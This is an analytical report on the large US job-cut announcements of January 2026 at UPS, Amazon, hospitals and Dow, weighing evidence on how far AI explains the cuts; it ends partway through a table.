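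UPS's total number of employees gives a rough check on the cuts. The company said in July that it had about 460,000 employees, 30,000 fewer than the 490,000 CBS News had reported in January. But both numbers are rounded, and CBS News gave no date for its figure. If that figure was from before the 2025 cuts, the decline covers a much longer period than the 2026 plan. UPS also bought other companies in 2025, and their workers would partly offset the cuts in the total.

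UPS said in April that it was on track to eliminate 30,000 positions in 2026, and it may well do so. In October it was still on track for its $3 billion in savings, according to Reuters' *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026).

The early financial results are broadly what UPS hoped for. In the second quarter, its US volume fell 3.3% from a year earlier, while US revenue rose 6% and US operating profit rose 21%. But fuel surcharges accounted for nearly half of the increase in revenue per parcel, and the profit figure excludes the cost of the buyouts.

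UPS's revenue grew again in the third quarter, but its profit fell (Yamanouchi, 2026, *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue*). Profit in the same quarter of 2025 included a one-time gain from selling property and leasing it back, which made the comparison harder.

UPS still planned to hire 100,000 seasonal workers for the 2026 holidays, its busiest time of year, according to *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter* (Estrada, 2026).

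## Why did Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs?

Amazon most likely cut the jobs to shrink a corporate workforce that it had expanded rapidly until 2022. The company said it was removing layers and bureaucracy, but the cuts were probably too large to have fallen mainly on managers. Its executives also expected AI to reduce the number of office workers the company needed, which may have affected the size or timing of the cuts, though there is little evidence that AI was already doing the work. These were office jobs, so the cuts were separate from the loss of Amazon parcel work at UPS.

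### The announcement of January 28, 2026

Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, told employees that the company was cutting about 16,000 roles. She said the aim was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". By "ownership", Amazon roughly means letting people make decisions about their own work.

Galetti didn't say in the message which teams would lose jobs or how many of the 16,000 were managers, and didn't mention AI. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) reported that the cuts affected corporate jobs worldwide. Amazon had already sent an email about them by mistake, according to DW.

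Galetti said Amazon would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic. Employees who didn't find another role at the company would get severance pay and help finding work elsewhere. Some of the people whose roles were cut may therefore have stayed at Amazon in other jobs.

She also wrote that Amazon did not plan "broad reductions every few months", but that every team would keep making adjustments.

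### The second half of an older plan

The January cuts completed a restructuring that Amazon had begun three months earlier. In October 2025, Amazon said it would cut about 14,000 corporate roles and expected to find more layers to remove in 2026. Galetti said in January that many teams had settled their changes in October, while others had only just finished.

GeekWire added the two rounds together and called the 30,000 cuts the largest workforce reduction in Amazon's history. The previous record was about 27,000, between late 2022 and early 2023. The 30,000 total is slightly imprecise because the October figure was an "overall reduction", which allowed for hiring in some areas, while the January figure was the number of roles the cuts would affect.

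The American Bazaar put the 30,000 cuts at nearly 10% of Amazon's corporate staff. *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market* (Chapman, 2025) puts that staff at about 350,000, which would make the share closer to 9%. The January round alone was between 4% and 5%.

Amazon had been preparing for job cuts before it announced the first round in October 2025. Its results for the third quarter, which ended four weeks before the announcement, included $1.8 billion in estimated severance costs, mostly for planned cuts, according to EcommerceBytes. That would be about $129,000 per role if it covered only the 14,000 October cuts, or $60,000 if it covered all 30,000 cuts across both rounds. Both figures are plausible for corporate staff, so the charge doesn't show how much of the January round Amazon had already planned.

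The UPS cuts also continued a program from 2025, so much of the January surge came from decisions that Amazon and UPS had begun carrying out that year.

### Layers, managers and over-hiring

Amazon was complaining about management layers before it began warning about AI and jobs. In a 2024 message to staff, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that years of fast growth had left the company with too many managers. He gave the example of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". He also set up a mailbox where employees could report needless bureaucracy.

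Jassy asked each major part of the company to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who don't manage anyone) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. If the number of individual contributors stays the same, that means about 13% fewer managers. A team could also reach the target without cutting any jobs by turning managers into individual contributors.

This target was much smaller than the later cuts. If Amazon had one manager for every five to seven other corporate employees, it would have had roughly 44,000 to 58,000 managers, and a 13% reduction would have removed about 6,000 to 8,000 of them. If all 30,000 people cut had been managers, Amazon would have lost more than half of its management. The real ratio may be different, but many of the people who lost their jobs were probably not managers.

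Overstaffing therefore fits the numbers better than excess organizational layers, which explain the cuts only in part. Amazon's corporate headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to an India Today report cited in Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*. If the company had about 350,000 corporate staff in 2022, as it did in 2025, it had added more than 230,000 in five years. The 57,000 jobs it has cut in two big reductions since then would be about a quarter of that growth.

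Amazon gave a similar explanation for the earlier reduction. When it began those cuts, Jassy told staff that the economy was difficult and that "we've hired rapidly the last several years". In a later message about another 9,000 cuts, he again pointed to years of added headcount. Companies used little generative AI at the time, so Amazon was evidently willing to make very large cuts without it.

Jassy said on an earnings call two days after the October 2025 announcement that the cuts were not really about finances and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". "It's culture," he said. The longer quotation in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) shows that he was talking about the organization, because he went on to say that a company growing as fast as Amazon had ends up with many more people and "a lot more layers". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy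 says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, instead took "culture" to mean that the employees were a poor cultural fit.

Amazon's results support the part about finances, at least in that the company was not in trouble. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amazon's quarterly profit had risen nearly 40% to about $21 billion. The increase overstates how much the business had improved, because the profit included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on Amazon's investment in the AI company Anthropic. Operating income, which excludes such gains, was flat at $17.4 billion, but it would have been about $21.7 billion without the severance costs and a $2.5 billion legal settlement.

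Andy Challenger also thought that over-hiring and excess layers explained Amazon's cuts better than the technology did. He was judging from outside the company, but his view fits its history.

Over-hiring explains the timing less well. The hiring boom had ended about three years before the October 2025 round, and Amazon had already cut 27,000 jobs in response. Executives may have had another reason to think the company could manage with still fewer people, and AI is an obvious candidate.

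### Three ways AI could have mattered

People who say AI caused the Amazon cuts can mean at least three things: that AI already does the work, that managers expect it to soon, or that Amazon is cutting its payroll to pay for AI investment. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

**Amazon was already using AI by the time of the cuts.** In a June 2025 message to staff, Jassy said the company had more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications built or in progress. Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI, and was using AI to forecast demand and decide where to keep stock.

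But Jassy didn't connect any of these tools to a number of jobs, and he wrote that Amazon was still at "the relative beginning". Good evidence that AI had replaced the workers would be particular teams doing the same work with fewer people after adopting a tool. Amazon's messages about the October and January cuts don't describe any such teams.

The Washington Examiner's *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending* also mentioned an effort to replace more than half a million jobs with robots. That effort has little bearing on the January cuts, since Amazon mostly uses robots in warehouses and the cuts were to corporate jobs.

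**Managers expect AI to do the work.** This explanation has much better evidence. In the same June 2025 message, Jassy wrote that some existing jobs at Amazon would require fewer employees while other kinds of work would require more, but he expected the total corporate workforce to shrink "in the next few years". He repeated the prediction about automated jobs in a television interview described by Fortune (2025).

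The first round of cuts came four months after the message. A manager who expects software to take over part of a team's work has a reason to cut jobs early, or at least less reason to defend them. Jassy also said "not right now at least," which means AI could still become a reason later.

Still, the message shows what Jassy expected, not how teams chose which jobs to cut. Amazon already wanted a leaner organization before he made the prediction. His expectation probably made executives more comfortable with deep cuts, but it's impossible to say how many of the 16,000 jobs Amazon would have kept without it.

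In her October message, Galetti made a different argument about AI. She called it the most transformative technology since the internet and said it was helping companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly" to keep up. By this reasoning, AI forces companies to move faster, and slow decisions hurt them more. A company could cut management layers for that reason even if AI couldn't do any manager's job.

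The January message announced the rest of the same restructuring but left out this argument. Such a change in wording could move thousands of jobs into or out of Challenger's AI category.

**Amazon is cutting payroll to pay for AI.** The company expected capital expenditure of about $125 billion in 2025 and more in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Soon after the January cuts, it put the 2026 figure at about $200 billion in its full-year results. That figure covers robotics and satellites as well as AI and chips, but most of the spending in the first nine months of 2025 went to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, and to its custom chips, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*.

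The savings from the job cuts are small by comparison. Assuming each corporate job costs Amazon $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, cutting 16,000 jobs would save $4 billion a year, or 2% of the planned spending. Cutting 30,000 would save $7.5 billion, about a tenth of the $75 billion increase in capital expenditure between 2025 and 2026, so Amazon had to find most of the extra money elsewhere.

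The savings would matter more for profits. Saving $7.5 billion a year would add almost $1.9 billion to each quarter's operating income, about 11% of Amazon's operating income in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon spreads the cost of data centers and chips over several years, so they reduce reported profits gradually, and a smaller payroll can offset some of that reduction.

Amazon also had reason to look for cash, because it planned to invest well over the $130.7 billion in cash flow it had in the twelve months to September 2025. Galetti said in the October message that one purpose of the cuts was "shifting resources" toward the company's biggest bets.

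Some evidence suggests that AI spending put pressure on payroll, although the job cuts could pay for only a small part of that spending. The main evidence against this is Jassy's statement that the October cuts were not really about finances. His statement deserves some weight, but a chief executive has a reason to avoid telling staff that they are losing their jobs to pay for data centers.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that managers expected AI to reduce the need for staff, weaker for the claim that Amazon cut the jobs to pay for investment, and weakest for the claim that AI had already taken over the work.

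### The Fresh and Go closures

On January 27, the day before the corporate cuts, Amazon said it would close its remaining Amazon Fresh grocery stores and Amazon Go convenience stores. It was also ending Amazon One, a system that let customers pay by scanning their palms. The American Bazaar described the closures as the end of years of attempts to make the two store formats work.

The 16,000 probably didn't include the store workers. Bloomberg and GeekWire both described those cuts as corporate, and Galetti's message didn't mention the stores. But the cuts may have included some office employees who supported Fresh and Go.

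Challenger's published tables don't show whether it counted the store jobs separately. If it did, they would probably be among the 6,291 technology cuts that remain after subtracting Amazon's 16,000. Autodesk and Pinterest account for up to about 1,800 of those, so some of the rest could be store jobs.

If Challenger did leave them out, the January total understates the number of jobs Amazon was eliminating. The closures were also easier to explain than the corporate cuts, because Amazon was giving up on a business that hadn't worked.

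### Smaller cuts later in 2026

Amazon made at least three more rounds of corporate cuts in the last months of 2026:

| Date | Jobs cut | Main areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early October | Fewer than 1,000 | The Stores division, which runs the main shopping site |
| Late October | About 250 | Devices and services |
| December 1 | Fewer than 1,000 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources |

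The early October cuts affected employees in the United States, India and the United Kingdom, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*. The affected teams included customer service, seller support and retail engineering, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*.

In June 2025, Jassy had described AI tools for work that two of those teams did. They included the customer service chatbot and software that helped independent sellers write product pages and get advice. Nearly half a million sellers were using Amazon's AI services. This overlap makes it more plausible that AI replaced workers in the October 2026 cuts than in the January ones, but these teams could have lost jobs for other reasons.

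Amazon cut jobs in its devices unit to improve efficiency and better match staff to product priorities, according to *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit* (Quasim, 2026).

Amazon told Seattle's KIRO 7 that the December round involved a "relatively small number of roles" (*Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026). A spokesperson said the new structure would help the company deliver on its priorities. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) reported that Amazon denied AI was behind these cuts. *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported only that Amazon had not said AI directly caused them.

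Together, the three rounds cut fewer than 2,250 jobs, less than 8% of the 30,000 cut in the earlier restructuring. Amazon therefore seems to have kept to its statement that it didn't plan broad reductions every few months.

These announcements don't show whether Amazon's corporate workforce is shrinking as Jassy predicted, because they leave out hiring and people who quit. The company's total headcount is little help, since most of its employees work in warehouses. That total rose by about 32,000 in the third quarter of 2025, more than the corporate jobs Amazon cut in October and January combined.

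## What lies behind the 17,107 cuts in health care?

No published source links most of these cuts to an employer. Hospitals that announced job cuts in January 2026 mostly blamed rising costs and reduced public funding, but the plans that gave a number add up to only about 1,000 jobs. Challenger may have misread an announcement by the hospital operator Trinity Health and overcounted by 13,000 or more. The figures closely fit this explanation, but no source confirms an error.

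### Why hospitals were short of money

Andy Challenger blamed the cuts on rising costs and lower payments from Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, and Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. He said some hospitals were also cutting pay and benefits.

Cost data support the first part of this explanation. Hospitals spent 5% more per day in January 2026 than a year earlier, according to HealthLeaders. Labor and supplies each cost 5% more, and drugs cost 7% more. Hospitals also had fewer patients to bring in money. *Kaufman Hall January 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes data from more than 1,300 hospitals showing that inpatient and outpatient volumes both fell that month.

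Two changes in federal policy threatened hospitals' income. In the summer of 2025, President Trump signed a budget law that cut federal health spending by more than $1 trillion, much of it from Medicaid. At the end of the year, enhanced subsidies expired for people who buy their own insurance through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Healthcare Dive expected higher premiums to lead some of these people to drop their coverage.

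Both changes hurt hospitals mainly by leaving more people uninsured. Emergency departments must examine and stabilize patients whether or not they can pay, so hospitals often keep treating people who lose their insurance. The hospitals still pay for staff, drugs and beds but may collect little or nothing. A hospital usually loses more revenue when a patient loses private insurance than when a patient loses Medicaid, because private insurers tend to pay higher rates.

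Some of this had begun by January. HealthLeaders reported that bad debt (bills that patients don't pay) and charity care had together risen 8% in a year. But hospitals expected most of the financial harm to come later. Trinity's operating revenue grew 6.6% to $25.4 billion in the year to June 2025, and its operating loss was $12.2 million, or about 0.05% of revenue. It projected that recent and future policy changes could reduce its annual revenue by $1.5 billion, or about 6%. Its January cuts were therefore at least partly a response to revenue it expected to lose.

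Health care as a whole was still adding jobs. It accounted for about 405,000 of the 584,000 jobs that US employers added in 2025, according to *Strip out health care and social services, the U.S. lost jobs* (Roytburg, 2026). But its growth had slowed from an average of 56,000 jobs a month in 2024 to 34,000 in 2025. In a story carried by the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), the economist Neale Mahoney described the slowdown as a return to the pre-pandemic pattern after hospitals had finished replacing burned-out workers. Even if all 17,107 cuts were real, they would equal about half the sector's average monthly job growth in 2025.

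### The announcements that can be found

Fierce Healthcare (2026), a trade publication, has the most detailed public list of layoffs in the sector. The table combines its January hospital entries with one for Teton Valley from Becker's ASC Review's *7 hospital, health system layoffs in January* and one for Valley Medical Group from Xtalks.

| Employer | Announced cuts | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
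| Pomona Valley Hospital, California | 265 | Federal and state payment cuts, $40 million shortfall |
| Alameda Health System, California | About 250 | Coming funding cuts |
| Erie County Medical Center, New York | About 150 | Low payments, and insurers denying or delaying claims |
| North Star Health Alliance, New York | About 120 | Payment dispute with the state |
| Hennepin Healthcare, Minnesota | 100 | $50 million budget gap |
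| Valley Medical Group | 41 | Long-standing financial pressure |
| ECU Health, North Carolina | 31 | State stopped funding a Medicaid pilot program |
| Teton Valley Health Care, Idaho | 26 | Financial pressure |
| Trinity Health, 15 states | Not disclosed | Low payments, rising costs, federal funding cuts |

The disclosed cuts total 983, or 6% of the 17,107, and not all of them are layoffs. Pomona Valley planned to eliminate 128 of its 265 positions through retirements and by closing vacant posts. Alameda had projected 296 layoffs but later reduced the plan to 187 full-time employees, according to Becker's ASC Review's *4 hospital, health system layoffs in February*.

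The stated reasons broadly support Andy Challenger's account, though some causes were local. Hennepin expected to lose $1.7 billion in Medicaid revenue over ten years, but the closure of UCare, a Minnesota insurer, had added to its immediate cash problem. North Star was in a dispute with New York's health department over the restructuring of its hospital.

Including doubtful cases still doesn't account for all 17,107 cuts. Vibra Healthcare was about to lay off 310 people at a hospital in Portland, Oregon, but it had announced the closure in December, so those cuts may not be in the January total. Three health insurers announced fewer than 560 cuts between them in January, but Challenger may have counted those under insurance, a separate category that had 712 cuts that month.

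The lists are certainly incomplete. They may miss small clinics and makers of medical products, which Challenger also counts under health care, and some employers don't disclose a number. But the lists would have to be missing a lot of announcements to account for another 16,000 cuts. From February through mid-October, the largest layoff with a disclosed number at a hospital company in Fierce Healthcare's tracker was 1,037 jobs, at a billing business owned by Tenet Healthcare. The lists would have had to miss more than fifteen cuts of that size in January.

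January's total was also about six times the sector's average from February to July, which was 2,887 announced cuts a month, based on Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026). The pressures on hospitals didn't ease in February, so they can't easily explain why January was so much higher.

### What Trinity announced

Trinity, a Catholic nonprofit with 92 hospitals, said in January that it would outsource some of its "revenue cycle" work, which includes coding treatments, billing and collections. It planned to cut 10.5% of the positions in that department.

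Trinity Health declined to tell Becker's Hospital Review how many jobs it was cutting from its revenue cycle workforce (*Trinity Health cuts revenue cycle workforce by 10.5%*). A spokesperson couldn't provide a number even for Michigan, according to WGVU's *Trinity Health to lay off over 10% of Revenue Cycle workforce*.

Trinity said in a statement that positions in the department would fall "by 10.5% across Trinity Health's national footprint", according to The Gazette's *MercyOne hospital in Mason City laying off 34 employees* (2026). A reader who overlooked the reference to the department could easily take that as 10.5% of Trinity's 133,000 employees, or 13,965 people.

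The real number must be much smaller. Official notices in Iowa listed 67 layoffs at a Trinity hospital in Des Moines, 34 at one in Mason City, and 40 jobs lost at a closing clinic. The size of the billing department isn't public, but Trinity Health's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Revenue Cycle Training* (2022) projected that 5,000 employees would receive training in this work in one year. A department of 5,000 would lose 525 jobs, and one of 10,000 would lose 1,050. These are rough guesses, because the training included staff who deal with patients on arrival and may not have reached everyone in billing.

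### How a misreading would fit the Michigan total

Challenger often records cuts at an employer's headquarters, so a mistaken entry for Trinity, which is based in Livonia, would probably appear in Michigan's January total. That total was 19,714, up from 2,923 a year earlier. The following reconstruction is an inference from published totals:

| Possible part of the Michigan total | Cuts |
| --- | --- |
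| 10.5% of Trinity's entire workforce | 13,965 |
| Dow | 4,500 |
| General Motors' Detroit-Hamtramck plant | 1,140 |
| Left for all other Michigan employers | 109 |
| Total recorded by Challenger | 19,714 |

The first three items add up to 19,605, or 99% of the state total. Subtracting 13,965 from the national health care figure leaves 3,142, close to the 2,876 cuts in January 2025 and to the monthly average later in 2026. The hospital cuts in the earlier table would then make up nearly a third of the sector's total instead of 6%, a more believable share for an incomplete list.

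The near-exact match in Michigan is partly luck. WARN Firehose's *Michigan Layoffs* (2026), which collects official layoff notices, lists seven for that month, covering about 1,577 workers. Including all seven instead of only General Motors' would put the sum 328 above Challenger's total. Challenger may have counted some of these layoffs in another month or missed them, and Dow's 4,500 is a rounded figure.

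Comparing January with ordinary months avoids having to choose which smaller employers to include. Michigan averaged 1,759 announced cuts a month from February to July. Subtracting that average and Dow's cuts from Michigan's January total leaves 13,455 unexplained. Subtracting the health care industry's average from its January total leaves 14,220. The state and industry figures therefore each include about 14,000 unexplained cuts, and the size of the possible Trinity error falls between the two estimates.

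The block must also be in health care if it came from one employer, because no other industry had more than 6,291 cuts nationwide after removing UPS from transportation and Amazon from technology. If none of Michigan's cuts were in health care, the state would account for more than a third of all the remaining cuts nationwide, though only about 3% of Americans live there.

### Other possible explanations

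It is possible, but seems unlikely, that a different Michigan health care employer announced a cut of about 14,000 jobs. That would have been the third-largest plan in the country that month, three times the size of Dow's, and would almost certainly have made national news. Trinity is the only Michigan organization in the lists of January hospital layoffs from Fierce Healthcare and Becker's ASC Review, and Michigan Public covered the state's high total without naming any Michigan employer behind it.

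Official notices don't point to one either. WARN Firehose classified none of the seven Michigan notices as health care, although it separately listed the closure of a Labcorp laboratory in Ann Arbor, with 76 jobs. Upjohn Institute's *Michigan layoff notices show continued pressure in EV supply chain, higher education*, a review of the first quarter, highlighted electric-vehicle suppliers and colleges. This evidence is limited because a company based in Michigan could cut jobs in other states and file its notices there.

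Trinity is very unlikely to have cut far more jobs than its statement implied. In September, Healthcare Dive still described the January round as 10.5% of revenue-cycle positions and put Trinity's workforce at 133,000. The workforce figure may have been out of date, since it was the same as in January.

There is also some evidence against a misreading. Challenger named Dow but not Trinity in its press release, which would be odd if it believed Trinity was cutting nearly 14,000 jobs. Challenger also has a category for outsourcing work to another US company, where Trinity's cuts would most obviously belong if its vendor was American, but it recorded no cuts there in January. However, Challenger could have filed the cuts under "Market/Economic Conditions" because Trinity emphasized its finances, and that category was large enough to include them.

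The firm hasn't published a correction either. In December, Blumenfeld described November's 7,345 health care cuts as the sector's most since January, which would be wrong if the true January figure were about 3,000. So the firm hadn't changed its count by then, though it may not have checked the Trinity entry.

A misreading is still the most likely explanation, because it accounts for the excess in both Michigan and health care with one known announcement. Challenger could settle the question by naming the employers in its health care total.

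### What a correction would change

Removing 13,965 cuts would reduce the January total to 94,470, plus the number of billing jobs Trinity actually cut. January 2026 would then rank below January 2023, so it would no longer be the highest January since 2009. Its total would still be 90% above January 2025's, instead of 118%.

The change would be much larger for health care. The sector's January cuts would be only 9% higher than a year earlier. Its total for the first eleven months of 2026 would fall from 45,082 to 31,117, which is 36% below the same period of 2025, not the 7% that Challenger reported. Michigan would drop from second to fourth among the states in January, behind Georgia, Washington and California.

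### Outsourcing rather than AI

Challenger attributed none of the January health care cuts to AI. As of July 2026, the only cuts in the sector it had attributed to AI were the 39 telehealth jobs from October 2025.

That record may miss some uses of AI, partly because of how Challenger sorts companies. In May 2026, Innovaccer, which makes software for hospitals, linked a reported 340 job cuts, most of them outside the United States, to its shift to AI-enabled operations. Since Challenger had no such entry under health care, it must have put the company in another industry, given the cuts another reason or left them out.

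Trinity cut billing jobs because it outsourced the work. The vendor might use AI to do the work with fewer people, but Trinity didn't say so, and billing software can automate tasks without AI. The vendor might also hire people to do it. Challenger's count of job cuts would include the positions Trinity eliminated without subtracting any the vendor created.

Trinity outsourced more work later in the year. In June it said it would move some technology support to another company, and in September it gave notice of 557 layoffs. These were due to run from October 25 to November 29 (Dailey, 2026, *Trinity Health in Livonia to lay off 557 employees starting in October*). Trinity said a specialist company could keep up with new technology more easily. It also cited financial pressure, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Interactive tracking for Michigan layoffs* (2026).

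Tenet's 1,037 layoffs followed the end of its contract to handle billing for CommonSpirit Health, another large hospital operator. CommonSpirit still has to bill its patients, so at least some of that work will continue under another employer.

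## Which employers linked their cuts to AI or automation?

Of the employers that linked their January cuts to AI, Dow announced by far the most, but it presented AI as only one part of a plan to lower costs during a slump in the chemical industry. Autodesk, Pinterest, Nike and Angi also mentioned AI or automation. The five companies announced up to about 7,400 cuts in total, close to the 7,624 that Challenger attributed to AI, though Challenger may not have counted all five companies' cuts that way.

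### What Dow announced

On January 29, 2026, Dow (2026) launched a program called Transform to Outperform. It planned to cut about 4,500 of its 34,600 jobs, or 13%, and to spend $600 million to $800 million on severance, roughly $133,000 to $178,000 per job. Other one-time costs would bring the total to between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

Dow aimed to raise operating EBITDA by at least $2 billion through the program. Operating EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, excluding unusual items. Dow expected $500 million of the increase in 2026, $1.2 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. About two-thirds would come from higher productivity and one-third from growth.

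Dow said it would reach the target "in part by utilizing AI and automation". It didn't say how large that part was, or how many of the 4,500 jobs it could cut because of AI. Dow is still the only employer that Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked to AI-attributed cuts in the text of its January report, and the firm probably counted all 4,500 under AI.

Dow's 4,500 job cuts were spread around the world, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors. Challenger counted 4,701 cuts in the chemical industry, so it evidently included all of Dow's. January's AI figure therefore probably includes jobs outside the United States.

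### What Dow expected AI to do

On an investor call transcribed in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Dow Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Karen Carter, then Dow's chief operating officer, presented the job cuts and AI as separate items. She said the 4,500 cuts would come from simplifying how Dow operates, which would speed up decisions and put jobs closer to growing markets. She then said Dow would use automation and AI to streamline work processes and lower costs. She later added that Dow was looking at its layers of management, much as Amazon was.

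When an analyst asked how AI fitted into the plan, Jim Fitterling, then Dow's chief executive, replied that "it's not all AI". Dow would go through each process from start to finish, remove unnecessary steps, and automate work that people still did by hand or passed between systems. Removing a step can eliminate a job without any new software, so it's hard to say which of the 4,500 cuts would depend on AI.

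Fitterling gave some examples of savings Dow was already making:

- Its lawyers used AI to research patents and to search documents for evidence in lawsuits.
- Its plants used drones and crawling machines with cameras during maintenance shutdowns, which reduced the need for scaffolding.

He didn't give a number of jobs for either. Some of the savings may not have involved Dow's own employees, since companies often hire outside lawyers and scaffolding contractors. Carter said the program would cut outside roles in addition to the 4,500.

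The analyst had also asked whether Dow had seen a return on its AI spending. Fitterling said the savings were "real numbers" but gave no figures. He expected to combine AI with robots at some point, but said Dow hadn't really started.

In the formal part of its notice to investors, Dow described the program as a way to simplify operations, cut costs and grow faster. It mentioned AI only in the press release reproduced at the end of the notice.

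The job cuts were probably only part of the planned savings. Two-thirds of $2 billion is about $1.3 billion. If each job cost Dow $150,000 a year, cutting 4,500 would save $675 million, about half of the $1.3 billion. The rest would have to come from measures such as the cheaper raw materials, better logistics and smaller contractor bills that Dow also wanted.

### The slump in chemicals

Dow had strong reasons other than AI to cut costs. On the day it announced the program, Dow (2026) reported a net loss of $1.5 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025 and $2.4 billion for the year, after a profit of $1.2 billion in 2024. Fourth-quarter prices were 8% lower than a year earlier, and sales volume was 2% lower. Fitterling described "an unprecedented industry downturn".

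Dow's day-to-day business was stronger than its losses suggested, because the losses included write-downs of plants and businesses. But its operating profit, which excludes such items, also fell, from $2.6 billion in 2024 to $0.4 billion in 2025. To protect its cash, Dow had already halved its dividend, sold a stake in some of its US infrastructure and delayed a large project in Canada.

Dow also forecast sales of $9.4 billion for the next quarter, below the $10.3 billion analysts expected, according to Reuters' *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs, forecasts weak revenue amid sluggish demand* (2026). Reuters attributed the industry's troubles to stagnant demand, oversupply and high production costs in Europe. The Associated Press instead linked the cuts to AI in its headline, *Dow to cut about 4,500 jobs as emphasis shifts to AI* (2026).

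Dow may have mentioned AI to please investors, but its shares fell 5.8% that morning. The weak sales forecast could easily explain the drop.

The cuts also followed two earlier rounds, for which Dow gave other reasons:

| Announced | Jobs | Dow's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | About 1,500 | Cost savings during economic uncertainty |
| July 2025 | 800, from closing three European plants | High costs and lasting problems in Europe |
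| January 2026 | About 4,500 | Simpler operations and lower costs, partly through AI and automation |

Challenger attributed no job cuts to AI in January 2025, when Dow announced the first of these rounds. A year later Dow was still trying to save money in the same downturn, but it gave a new explanation for its cuts. That moved them from another category into AI, where they probably made up most of the total.

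Dow's explanation may still be true. The 2026 plan was three times the size of the one in January 2025, and Dow may have thought better tools would let it cut more deeply. Fitterling said the company had spent money from an earlier savings program on digital technology and had built a central store of company data for AI to use. Those investments make it less likely that Dow mentioned AI only for show.

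The slump best explains why Dow needed large savings. AI may help explain why Dow thought it could operate with 13% fewer people, but the company offered little evidence that AI could already do the work of the people it was cutting.

### What happened at Dow later in 2026

Dow's results improved sharply within months of the announcement. Dow (2026) said in April that profit margins had started to recover in March, as the conflict in the Middle East disrupted global supplies. Its second-quarter prices were 20% higher than a year earlier. Dow (2026) reported a net profit of $802 million for the quarter, compared with a loss of $801 million a year earlier. Its operating EBITDA was $2.3 billion, as much as in the last three quarters of 2025 combined.

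Cost cuts helped Dow's profit, but higher polyethylene prices mattered much more. Reuters' *Dow beats profit estimates on higher polyethylene prices, boosts savings target* (2026) mentioned both. Dow expected all its savings and growth programs to contribute a little over $1.3 billion in 2026, while operating EBITDA rose by $1.6 billion in the second quarter alone. Sales were still growing in the third quarter, rising 13% to $11.3 billion (Dow, 2026).

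Dow kept the program despite the recovery. In July it raised its estimate of the program's 2026 benefits by about $200 million, to roughly $700 million. This decision is weak evidence about the role of AI. Dow might have scaled back the cuts if they had been only an emergency response to low prices, but it could also have kept them because it expected prices to fall again once supplies returned to normal.

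Dow's job cuts were moving more slowly than its savings. In its second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), Dow gave the end of 2027 as the date for substantially completing the cuts. By June 30, 2026, it had recorded $472 million in severance costs but paid out only $18 million. At Dow's projected cost per job, that payout would cover about 100 to 135 people.

More people than that may have left, because Dow could pay them later or in installments. Still, the small sum suggests that most of the program's early benefits did not come from these job cuts. By the same date, Dow had substantially completed the 1,500 job cuts it had announced 17 months earlier, in January 2025.

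The savings weren't visible in Dow's overhead either. In January, an analyst had asked whether selling, general and administrative expenses would fall. In the second quarter, they rose 54% from a year earlier, to $535 million. Some of the increase may have come from one-time costs of the program, so the increase doesn't show that the plan was failing.

Carter, who had become chief executive by July, said the program was ahead of plan and that its effects would grow into 2027. She didn't mention AI in her summary of its progress, and Dow still hadn't said how many jobs AI had made unnecessary.

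### Autodesk, Pinterest, Nike and Angi

Autodesk and Pinterest were mainly moving resources toward AI. Autodesk, which makes design software for engineers and architects, cut about 1,000 jobs as it shifted spending to AI and its cloud platform. It was also reorganizing its sales operations.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, planned to cut less than 15% of its staff, or fewer than 780 people. The Associated Press reported that the cuts were partly due to "increased usage of AI". Pinterest put more emphasis on moving resources to AI-focused teams and products than on having software take over work, and it was also changing how it sold advertising.

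A company can make this kind of change even if AI can't do any of the jobs it cuts. It might cut a team that works on an older product and use the savings to hire AI engineers. The company could end up with almost as many employees as before, but Challenger would still count every job it cut.

Nike made the clearest connection between automation and the jobs it cut. It eliminated 775 jobs, mainly at distribution centers, while speeding up its use of automation. Automated equipment, which doesn't necessarily use AI, can move and sort products that workers would otherwise handle. But Nike also wanted simpler operations and higher profits, so automation may not account for all the cuts.

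Angi, which connects homeowners with tradespeople, linked about 350 job cuts to greater efficiency from AI. Like Dow, it was also trying to lower its operating costs.

UPS and Amazon didn't give AI as the reason for their January cuts, and each planned more cuts than the total attributed to AI.

### Can these employers account for all 7,624 cuts?

The companies in the table could account for nearly all the cuts in Challenger's January total. The table subtracts each company's cuts from that total in turn. It uses 780 for Pinterest, so the last three remainders would be higher if Pinterest cut fewer jobs.

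| Employer | Cuts | Link to AI or automation | Left of the 7,624 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dow | About 4,500 | One part of a wider efficiency plan | 3,124 |
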